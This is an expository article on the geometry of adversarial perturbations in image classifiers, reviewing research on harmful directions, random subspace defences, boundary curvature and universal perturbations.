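# Why adversarial perturbations may concentrate in a few directions of input space, and whether random subspaces filter them out

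## Adversarial perturbations, directions and subspaces

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, so a perturbation is also a list of numbers, with a direction and a size. A step that changes the label in one direction has almost no effect in most others. If only a few directions are harmful, a possible defence is to give the classifier only a random part of its input, which might exclude most of them.

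Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image could alter a network's answer. They found these changes by searching for those that would most increase the network's prediction error. Networks with other architectures or other training data often failed on the same altered images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks fail because they are too linear, whereas early speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The problem remains open. According to Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, adversarial training is the defence that has best withstood adaptive attacks, which are computed with full knowledge of the defence. It searches for a worst-case perturbation at every training update, and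 a search of K steps means training takes roughly K times as much computation.

### Classifiers, budgets and margins

A classifier takes an input x with d coordinates, computes a number called a logit for each label, and predicts the label with the largest logit. The number d is the ambient dimension. A 32×32 colour image has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. With two labels, the prediction depends only on the difference between the logits, called the score f(x), which is positive for one label and negative for the other. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the score changes with each coordinate. A small perturbation δ changes the score by roughly the dot product of the input gradient with δ.

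The budget ε is the largest size allowed for δ under a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of coordinates that change by any amount. Most authors state ε as an absolute number, but Johnson and Rim state it relative to the length of the input, so their ε = 0.02 allows a change 2% as long as the image. The margin distance m is the ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point that gets another label.

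Suppose a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, on those 3,072 coordinates has weights that are all +0.01 or −0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and some image scores 2. The length of w is 0.01 × √3072, about 0.554. The shortest path to a score of zero is in the direction opposite to w, so m = 2/0.554, or about 3.6. For other norms, *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves a formula that here reduces to |f(x)| divided by the ℓq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is the norm of the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, q = 1 and the ℓ1 norm of w is 30.72, so a change of 0.065 per coordinate is enough, about 17 brightness steps out of 255. Under an ℓ0 budget, each coordinate can move the score by at most 0.01, so the attacker has to change at least 200 of them.

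If the attacker picks a direction at random, the dot product of w with that unit vector is typically about 0.01 in size, so the step would need a length of around 200. The diagonal of the cube of valid images is only 55, so a step in a typical direction can't change the classifier's output without leaving the cube, even though the classifier is fragile in one direction.

### The linear explanation

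Goodfellow and colleagues start from the same dot product. Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, the best attack on a linear classifier moves every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude a, the score shifts by εad. This shift grows with the dimension d while the change to each coordinate stays at ε, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Godfrey and colleagues note that this requires the weights to keep their scale as the dimension rises. If training shrinks them as coordinates are added, the growth slows or stops.

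For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace w with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and take a single step of size ε along its sign. They call this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a step of ε = 0.25 raised the error of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network (a network of piecewise-linear units) to 89.4%. A single linear step should not work so well if the networks were highly nonlinear near the data. Later attacks mostly repeat the step many times and project the perturbation back onto the set of allowed perturbations after each one, so they are called projected gradient descent. This projection is unrelated to the subspaces discussed below.

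A control experiment supports the idea that a perturbation's direction matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise of ±ε in every pixel, and the fast gradient sign method still produced 86.2% error. Training on adversarial perturbations instead reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it rarely aligns with the directions that cause errors.

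They also concluded that adversarial examples fill "broad subspaces" rather than scattered pockets, since any direction with a positive dot product with the loss gradient works if ε is large enough. Half of all directions meet that condition, but this is compatible with "few directions" because the ε required depends on the direction. In the example above, a typical direction needs a step more than fifty times as long as the best one, so under a realistic budget only directions well aligned with the gradient work.

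Proponents of the linear account concede that it has limits. To test whether networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they compared the wrong labels that two models gave to adversarial images both had misclassified. A linear classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time, while a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour therefore accounts for much of the agreement between models, but not all of it. The role of dimension is better supported than the linear explanation for it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as input dimension increases, but does not settle whether the cause is the architecture of the networks or high-dimensional geometry in combination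 with the data.

### Subspaces and principal components

A subspace of dimension k consists of all linear combinations of k independent vectors. For example, a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space. The projection P onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the part perpendicular to it. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the kept and discarded parts add up to the squared length of the original vector, so we can measure the share of squared length that a projection keeps.

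Some directions matter more to the data than others, and the covariance matrix records which. For n data points with mean μ it is

Σ = (1/(n−1)) · Σₖ (xₖ − μ)(xₖ − μ)ᵀ,

where the sum on the right runs over the points. The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. Principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ, ordered by eigenvalue: the data vary most along the leading component, next most along the one perpendicular to it with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on. As Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show, the span of the leading k components is also the k-dimensional subspace that best approximates the centred data in squared error.

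An off-manifold direction is one along which the data vary little or not at all. In a collection of centred digits, for example, the corner pixels give such directions because they are blank in nearly every image. Bandeira and colleagues plot the eigenvalues in order for the 60,000 MNIST training images, each a vector of 784 pixel values. Analysts usually look for an elbow in such a plot, a point after which the variance drops away, but the elbow for MNIST is poorly defined. Any count of off-manifold directions in real images therefore depends partly on the cutoff the analyst chooses.

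### Random subspaces

A random subspace is drawn without looking at the data or the classifier. One common way to draw it is to take the span of k vectors whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers, which favours no direction. *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2002) notes that these vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions. Multiplying by the matrix whose rows are these vectors is therefore nearly the same, up to scale, as projecting onto the subspace. The other common way is to pick k of the d input coordinates at random and drop the rest, which gives a coordinate subspace.

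A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps about k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. To show this, Dasgupta and Gupta observe that projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random unit vector onto a fixed subspace, such as the one spanned by the first k coordinates. The d squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1 and have equal expectations by symmetry, so each averages 1/d and the sum of k of them averages k/d. With d = 3,072 and k = 307, the expected share is 10%, and by their bound the actual share falls outside the range from 7% to 13% with probability below 0.4%. Lengths scale with √(k/d), so keeping 10% of the squared length means keeping about 32% of the length.

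The rule applies only to a fixed vector, meaning one chosen without knowing the random subspace. Someone who knows the subspace can choose a vector that lies entirely inside it, so projecting it onto the subspace leaves it unchanged.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends the rule from one vector to all the distances within a set of points. Take n points in d dimensions and a tolerance γ between 0 and 1. If

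k ≥ 4 ln n / (γ²/2 − γ³/3),

then some linear map into k dimensions changes every squared distance between two of the points by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. A random projection, multiplied by √(d/k) to make up for the lost length, is such a map with positive probability. Bandeira and colleagues add that replacing the 4 by 6 makes a single draw succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The proof applies a one-vector bound to each pair of points and adds up the chances of failure. In the form given by *The Statistical Compass* (2026) for Gaussian matrices with entries of variance 1/k, that chance is at most 2·exp(−kγ²/8) per pair.

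The lemma is famous because its condition on k does not depend on the ambient dimension, but its guarantee is less impressive for image collections of ordinary size. With n = 60,000, it requires 529 dimensions for γ = 0.5 and 2,539 for γ = 0.2, which is more than three times MNIST's original 784. The lemma also applies only to ℓ2 distances. Bandeira and colleagues point out that no comparable reduction is possible in general for ℓ1 or ℓ∞, so the lemma gives no direct guarantee about perturbations measured by their largest coordinate.

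Random coordinates keep a fraction k/d of a vector's squared length on average, but the fraction can vary from draw to draw. If all entries of the vector have the same magnitude, as with w in the example, any 307 of the 3,072 coordinates keep exactly 307/3,072 of its squared length. If only one entry is non-zero, a random coordinate subspace keeps the whole vector with probability k/d and otherwise none of it, whereas a Gaussian subspace would keep about a tenth of its squared length nearly every time. Bandeira and colleagues measure how uneven a vector is by the ratio of its largest entry to its length, which ranges from 1/√d when all entries have the same magnitude to 1 when only one is non-zero. Random coordinates therefore keep a much more consistent fraction of a perturbation spread over the whole image than of one that alters a few pixels.

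### What "few directions" can mean

Three different claims go by this phrase, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim that adversarial perturbations concentrate in a few directions can mean that few directions are harmful at a given input. A two-label linear classifier is the extreme case, because only the component of the perturbation δ along the weight vector w has any effect. Johnson and Rim tested the claim for networks on MNIST. They computed a low-dimensional subspace from a network's weights and its internal state at an input, then removed the part of each adversarial perturbation inside that subspace. Attack success fell from 28.01% to 9.20%, compared with 25.42% when they used a random subspace of the same dimension. Most of the harm therefore lay in the computed subspace, although about a third of the original success rate remained. Johnson and Rim do not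 claim that the result carries over to larger images.

Concentration can also mean that the same few directions are harmful at many inputs, which makes a universal perturbation (one fixed change that alters the label of many different images) possible. Inputs can each have only a few harmful directions without sharing them. For example, if a classifier labels points by whether they lie inside or outside a sphere centred on the origin, the most harmful direction at every point other than the centre lies along the radial line through that point. Together, these lines span the whole space.

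Concentration in a few directions can also mean that perturbations favour directions along which the data vary little. Godfrey and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that, when data lie on a curved surface within input space, adversarial perturbations tend to point at right angles to that surface. These directions may not be few. If images with 3,072 coordinates varied along only 100 directions, the remaining 2,972 would point off the surface, and the harmful directions could span most of the space.

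### Confining the attacker and confining the classifier

A subspace V can restrict either the attacker's perturbations or the classifier's input. In the first case, the classifier receives the full input x + δ, but the attacker may use only perturbations δ in V. Godfrey and colleagues consider a system with 500 input dimensions, of which an adversary can change 50. In the second case, the attacker may change anything, but the classifier receives only the projection onto V, P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ, so the part of δ outside V has no effect.

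Projecting the perturbation is easy to confuse with projecting the weights because, for a linear classifier, both give the same response to δ: w·(Pδ) = (Pw)·δ. Their responses to the image x differ. If only the perturbation is projected, the classifier still computes its score from w·x, whereas a classifier with projected weights has only (Pw)·x and so loses part of the signal along with part of the perturbation. A classifier trained on projected inputs will in general learn different weights, and its input gradient will lie inside V, where an attacker who knows V can use the entire perturbation budget. Godfrey and colleagues make the same distinction about earlier experiments that compressed images before classification, noting that compression reduces the ambient dimension but does not confine the attacker to a subspace of the ambient space.

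## Why a single input has few harmful directions

### The smallest perturbation

Close to an input x, a network behaves almost like a linear classifier, for which the shortest harmful perturbation has a simple formula. If there are C labels, the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix whose C rows are the gradients of the logits, so a small perturbation δ changes the logits by about J(x)δ. Many networks consist of linear layers separated by rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks, the approximation is exact until δ is large enough to switch some unit on or off.

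Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, derive the formula for the correct label y and the runner-up label k. They define

m = f_y(x) − f_k(x) and w = ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x),

so m is here the gap between two logits, not the margin distance. The runner-up overtakes the correct label once w·δ ≥ m. Any δ has a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part makes δ longer and adds nothing to w·δ, so the shortest solution has none of it:

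δ* = m w/‖w‖².

The length of δ* is m/‖w‖, which is the margin distance if the linear approximation holds that far. In the earlier example, the score is 2 and the weight vector has length 0.554, so the length of δ* is again about 3.6.

The nearest boundary may belong to a label other than the runner-up. A label whose score trails by 1 with ‖w‖ = 0.5 has its boundary at a distance of 2, while one that trails by 2 with ‖w‖ = 4 has its boundary at only 0.5. *DeepFool* (2015) therefore compares the boundaries with all the other labels and projects the input onto the closest. Whichever boundary is closest, δ* is a multiple of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so it lies in the row space, the set of all linear combinations of the rows, which has at most C dimensions.

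Since only differences between logits affect the label, C − 1 dimensions are enough. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, that is at most nine of the 3,072 input dimensions. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a usual input size of 224×224 pixels in three colours, it is at most 999 of 150,528. A perturbation perpendicular to all of these directions does not affect the label to first order.

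A similar rule applies to attacks that follow the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at step t is J(x + δ_t)ᵀv_t, where v_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. This gradient is again a linear combination of the rows of a Jacobian, so Liu and colleagues conclude that every step stays in a subspace of at most C dimensions.

### How far the subspace moves

That conclusion holds for each step separately. The Jacobian changes with the point, so each step has its own row space. The gradients from 40 steps on a ten-class problem could in principle span 40 dimensions instead of nine. The row space also differs between inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that the vectors perpendicular to the boundary near many different inputs typically span more dimensions than there are classes.

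Common attacks also leave the row space at the first step. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves along the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), its sign is (1, 1), which points in a different direction. Clipping pixel values to the valid range also changes the direction. The algebra therefore applies to small ℓ2 perturbations that keep every pixel within its valid range.

The gradient turns faster in some networks than in others. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the cosine similarity between successive input gradients during projected gradient descent, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 (about 41°) for a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.198 (about 79°) for one trained with a budget of 0.2. These figures do not directly measure how far the row space moves, because some of the turning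 may happen within a fixed row space as the loss shifts weight from one rival label to another.

### Low-rank images are a different matter

Liu and colleagues support their theory with measurements of singular values, but these concern a different kind of rank from the one in the theory. Each colour channel of an image is a matrix of pixel values. Any matrix is a weighted sum of patterns, each the product of one column vector and one row vector. The weights are the matrix's singular values, and the number of non-zero weights is its rank. They attacked 1,000 images in each setting and compared the singular values before and after. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. When they rebuilt perturbations from just the top 20% of singular values, the median ℓ2 size rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

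Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, had made similar measurements and stated that they first reshape the perturbation from a vector into an image. They also built an attack that searches only among perturbations of a chosen rank. Ordinary projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 1.8%. The low-rank attack cut it to 8% when each channel of the perturbation was limited to 10% of full rank, and to 2.5% when the limit was 30%.

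The rank of the image matrix does not limit the number of directions in input space that an attacker can use. A change to a single pixel is a rank-one matrix, and the 1,024 single-pixel changes in a 32×32 channel span the channel's whole space, so an attacker could use only rank-one perturbations and still need every dimension. Conversely, a fixed perturbation that brightens only the diagonal pixels is a single direction in input space, even though its matrix has full rank.

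The histograms are weaker evidence than the rebuilt perturbations because they track the image's singular values. Moving every row of an image down by one, and the bottom row to the top, changes most of its pixels but none of its singular values. The rebuilt perturbations and the rank-limited attack show that effective perturbations can have a simple row-and-column structure, which saves memory, but this is not evidence for or against the argument about the Jacobian.

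An attacker who sees only the predicted label has to estimate the gradient by probing the classifier with random vectors. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the gradients of a different model, and drew the probes from its compressed space. Against an ImageNet vision transformer, this reduced the median size of the perturbation found by HopSkipJump, an established attack, from 1.63 to 1.07. Gradients from other images and another model evidently narrow the search, although the autoencoder is non-linear, so its outputs need not form a subspace.

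### Removing seven directions

The removal test described earlier checks more directly whether a subspace computed at one input contains the harm. Johnson and Rim obtain their subspace without gradients, by rewriting what each ReLU layer does. Let z be the vector that enters the layer and v the unit vector along its negative part. Taking away the component of z along v gives exactly the layer's output:

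ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

For z = (3, −4, −3), the negative part is (0, −4, −3), with length 5, so v = (0, −0.8, −0.6). The dot product v·z is 5, and z − 5v = (3, 0, 0), which is z with its negative entries set to zero. Johnson and Rim reach the same identity by treating |z| as a Householder reflection, or mirror image, of z, and call the result the low-rank Householder expansion.

Leaving out the constant terms, a network with L weight matrices becomes

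W_L (I − v_{L−1}v_{L−1}ᵀ) W_{L−1} ⋯ (I − v₁v₁ᵀ) W₁x.

Multiplying this out gives one term without any v, the product of the weight matrices, which is the same for every input. The other 2^(L−1) − 1 terms each contain at least one v and have rank one. Together they respond to the input only through L − 1 vectors, W₁ᵀ⋯W_ℓᵀv_ℓ for ℓ = 1 to L − 1. Each vector is the part of the signal that one layer discards, carried back to the input through the transposed weights.

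This subspace differs from the Jacobian's row space. Its dimension depends on the network's depth, whereas the row space's dimension depends on the number of labels. The expansion excludes the term that is the same for every input, and its reflections reproduce the ReLU's output at x but not at every nearby input.

Johnson and Rim tested a small convolutional network on MNIST. After they rewrote its max-pooling layers as ReLUs, the expansion gave seven vectors in the 784-dimensional input space. They attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, under an ℓ2 budget of one tenth of each image's length. Removing these seven directions cut attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions cut it to 25.42% (the median of five nearly identical trials).

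This is good evidence that the seven directions are special, but it doesn't show that they contain most of each perturbation. Many successful perturbations only just cross the boundary, so removing a modest part of them is enough to restore the label. With a budget of 0.075 instead of 0.1, the same attack succeeded on 11.08% of images, so shrinking every perturbation by a quarter without changing its direction would have cut the success rate to roughly 11% or less. The measured 9.20% is compatible with a subspace that holds only somewhat more than a quarter of the perturbations' effect.

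Johnson and Rim also used the seven vectors as perturbations, stepping both ways along each one by up to three times the budget. This fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors, but AutoAttack fooled it on far more without exceeding the budget. This is partly because the vectors do not depend on the label. They show the directions in which the network amplifies changes, which may not lead to the nearest boundary.

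The evidence comes from one network, one dataset and small perturbation budgets. The removal test, for example, used perturbations of about 0.9 in absolute length. The description also becomes less accurate as a perturbation grows and switches more units. A training method built on the same expansion matched 40-step adversarial training up to a relative budget of 0.012, but trailed it by almost 16 percentage points at 0.15.

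### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, approached the problem by counting. They looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that all fit the budget and all fool the network at one input. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the label changes. To first order, a perturbation of length ε achieves this if the cosine of its angle with g is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖), a ratio that Tramèr and colleagues print upside down. Their lemma gives the largest possible number of such directions:

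k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the brackets mean rounding down. The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/α² of them can reach α². To attain the limit, Tramèr and colleagues rotate the coordinate axes until g makes the same angle with k of them, which gives each a cosine of 1/√k. In three dimensions, g would be the diagonal of a cube and the perturbations would be three of its edges. They then scale the k vectors to length ε and try each one on the network.

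The lemma also shows that such a count depends strongly on the budget. For a two-label linear classifier, γ/‖g‖ is the margin distance, so the count is the square of the ratio of the budget to the margin distance, rounded down. In the earlier example, with a margin distance of about 3.6, there is one direction at a budget of 5, four at 7.3 and about a hundred at 36. Only the component along w matters at any of these budgets, but with a large budget a perturbation can succeed even when most of its length is perpendicular to w.

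Tramèr and colleagues worked on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which is large given that Johnson and Rim put the typical length of an MNIST image at about 9.2. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 adversarial directions per input, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable inputs. On average, 24.87 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the first, and only 2.24 also fooled the second.

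Other search methods found far fewer directions on the fully connected networks. A search limited to the region where the network is exactly linear found 2.58 directions on average, of which 0.45 transferred.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the larger counts. Tramèr and colleagues construct perpendicular vectors and then clip the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still exactly perpendicular. The averages of 44 and 25 therefore count successful perturbations, and the number of independent dimensions remains uncertain.

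Their own search enforces the pixel limits and the right angles during the optimisation. It looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. On CIFAR-10 they stopped the search at 50 directions per image, which it reached for all 100 test images. On MNIST it found fewer than 30 for over 95% of images, probably because most MNIST pixels are already close to the limits of their range. The table gives the remaining CIFAR-10 accuracy when the attacker could use only the first, second, fifth or tenth direction found for each image.

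| Training | ℓ2 budget | First | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

Without any attack, the networks were 95.3% accurate after ordinary training and 90.8% accurate after adversarial training. At a budget of 0.5, perturbing along any one of the first ten directions was enough to make the ordinarily trained network misclassify every image.

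Finding 50 directions this way is more surprising than finding 44 with the lemma. In an exactly linear two-label classifier, the first direction found would be w, and nothing perpendicular to it could change the label. With ten labels, and ignoring pixel limits, the search would run out after nine directions. The linear argument therefore can't account for all the harmful directions at these distances. Fifty is only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions, but the search stopped there, so the true number may be much higher.

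### Where the decision boundary bends

Curvature can supply the extra directions. A step δ from x changes the gradient of the logit difference by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If H were zero, the gradient would stay fixed at w. If only r of H's eigenvalues are large, the gradient can turn during an attack, but near x it stays close to the span of w and r other directions, which has about r + 1 dimensions. The number of harmful directions therefore depends on how many directions the boundary curves in.

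In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary and computed the principal curvatures there, which describe how sharply the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions within it. Most were close to zero, and the boundary bent noticeably in only a few directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) argues that moving an input along a flat direction cannot materially affect its class.

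The gradient of the loss tends to point along directions in which the loss curves strongly. On CIFAR-10, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the direction in which the loss curves most, and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space would typically have a cosine of around 0.01.

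The curvature of a ReLU network's boundary is hard to measure because the boundary consists of flat pieces. Strictly speaking, the curvature is zero within each piece and undefined at the joins, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* points out. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with a smooth activation function.

They also tested earlier formulas on spheres of known curvature and found errors. The formula Fawzi and colleagues print is meant to remove the component along the boundary's normal, but it doesn't scale the gradient to unit length. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where every curvature should be 0.1, its average error was about 150,000. With the scaling, the average error was 0.01, which is what a single spurious zero among ten curvatures would produce. If Fawzi and colleagues' code followed the printed formula, the sizes of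 the curvatures they reported are unreliable.

The broader pattern has better support. With their corrected method, Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary curves notably more in subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it further from the inputs.

But curvature matters more in some networks than in others. Tramèr and colleagues tried a second-order search on an MNIST network with smooth units and found only small entries in the Hessian. The best perturbation perpendicular to the gradient did not change the label, so the search found only one harmful direction per input.

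To compare the curved directions at different images, Fawzi and colleagues also combined the most curved directions at 100 training images into one subspace of 200 dimensions. The boundary near unseen validation images was also strongly curved along the leading directions of this subspace. Adversarial perturbations projected onto it kept 64% of their length for one network and 60% for the other. Random noise kept 25%, as the k/d rule predicts for 200 dimensions out of 3,072. In squared length, the subspace held about 41% and 36% of the adversarial perturbations, about six times the 6% it held of the noise, but more than half still lay outside it.

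## Harmful directions shared by many inputs

Fawzi and colleagues' result suggests that different inputs share some of their harmful directions. If they share enough, an attacker doesn't need a new perturbation for each image.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single vector v of limited size that changes the network's labels for most images. They call the share of images whose label changes the fooling rate, and they count a change whether or not the network's first label was correct.

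Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the shortest extra step that carries x + v across a decision boundary, and adds that step to v. If the new v exceeds the size budget, the algorithm projects it back within the budget. It repeats the pass until the fooling rate on the set reaches a target.

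The perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with a budget of 10 brightness steps out of 255 per coordinate, changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on the network. With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, about 4% of the average length of an image, they changed between 82.0% and 90.3%. For GoogLeNet, 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, were enough to change more than 30% of the labels. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks.

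A network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images, and the five were almost perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of at most 0.1. Their number makes universal perturbations hard to remove by training. After VGG-F was trained further on images altered by ten of them, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of the same training, the rate was 80.0%.

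### Correlated boundary normals

The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label is normal to the decision boundary at the point where it meets it. In a two-label linear classifier, every normal lies along the weight vector w. If the normals near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, would have to be about as long as a random one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation would need an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images, ten times their budget of 2,000. At that budget, random vectors fooled the network CaffeNet on 10% of images and the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

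To measure the correlation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the normal near each of many images, scaled it to unit length and made it a column of a matrix N. The singular values of N show how many directions the normals fill. (Liu and colleagues' singular values instead describe the pixel grid of a single image.) If all the normals were parallel, only one singular value would be non-zero. The values fall slowly for random unit vectors but fell quickly for CaffeNet's normals, so a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input holds most of the normals. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot both curves but don't state what share of the squared length any given number of directions holds. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) also reports a quick decay for a matrix of perturbations computed image by image.

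They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used to compute those singular vectors. This vector changed the label of nearly 38% of them, almost four times the rate for a random vector from the whole space.

A rough linear estimate helps to interpret the 38%. With 150,528 input dimensions, a random perturbation has to be about 388 times as long as the shortest one that crosses the boundary, so the figure of 20,000 implies a typical distance to the boundary of about 52. If the 100-dimensional subspace contained every normal, a random vector from it would have a cosine of about 0.1 with each, so a vector of length 2,000 would have a component of about 200 along the normal. That is more than enough to cross the boundary, but half of all such vectors point away from it. Treating the cosines as Gaussian gives an expected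 fooling rate of 40%. If the subspace held only half of each normal's squared length, the estimate would still be 36%. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a shared subspace exists, but little information about how much of each normal lies inside it.

The choice of vector within the subspace also matters, since the random vector's 38% is far below the 85% that the algorithm reached by choosing a direction. This gap counts against what *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* suggests, that any perturbation in such a subspace should work well as a universal one.

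### Universal perturbations without shared normals

Correlated normals are enough to explain universal perturbations if the boundary is flat. For curved boundaries, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* proposes instead that the boundary bends around many inputs along the same few directions. Suppose an input lies inside a sphere of radius 10, at a distance of 1 from the surface. A step at right angles to the normal at the nearest surface point reaches the surface after √(2 × 10 × 1 − 1²), or about 4.4. If the boundary were flat, a step in that direction would never reach it, however long. Inputs with different normals can therefore share a harmful direction if their boundaries curve around them along it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, reports that most of the energy (squared length) of universal perturbations lies in the subspace of shared high-curvature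 directions.

In an extreme case, every direction is universal. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a classifier that gives one label to everything inside a ball of radius 1 and another label to everything outside, with data spread evenly through the ball. They prove that a step of length ε in any fixed direction carries at least

1 − exp(−ε²d/8)

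of the points out of the ball. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is 97.8%. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, and a fixed step is nearly perpendicular to the radius at most points. Yet the normals to the sphere span the whole space.

The existence of a universal perturbation is therefore not evidence that the normals are correlated. But the ball is a poor model of CaffeNet, because in a ball a random direction would work as well as a carefully chosen one. The evidence for shared directions is the gap between 10% and 85%, together with the singular values.

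### Computing the shared direction from a few images

If inputs share their most sensitive directions, a small sample should be enough to find them. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, tested this with a method that uses neither labels nor decision boundaries. They chose a hidden layer and looked for the input perturbation that changes its output most. If J(x) is now the Jacobian of that layer and x₁, …, x_b are a batch of images, they maximise

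Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1.

Stacking the Jacobians vertically gives a matrix A, and the sum becomes ‖Av‖_q^q. The solution is the (p,q)-singular vector of A. When p = q = 2, this is the ordinary leading singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets used q = 10 and p = ∞, which matches a limit on the largest coordinate.

They find it with a generalised power method, which repeats four operations:

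1. Multiply v by A to get the change in each hidden unit for each image.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1, here 9, and keep its sign. The units that change most then dominate.
3. Multiply the result by Aᵀ, which carries it back to the input space.
4. Replace each coordinate by its sign, +1 or −1, and use the result as the new v.

When v stops changing, they multiply it by 10 to bring the perturbation to the maximum allowed size. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, A would take up about 30 terabytes, so they never build it. Instead, they compute the products with A and Aᵀ directly using automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training.

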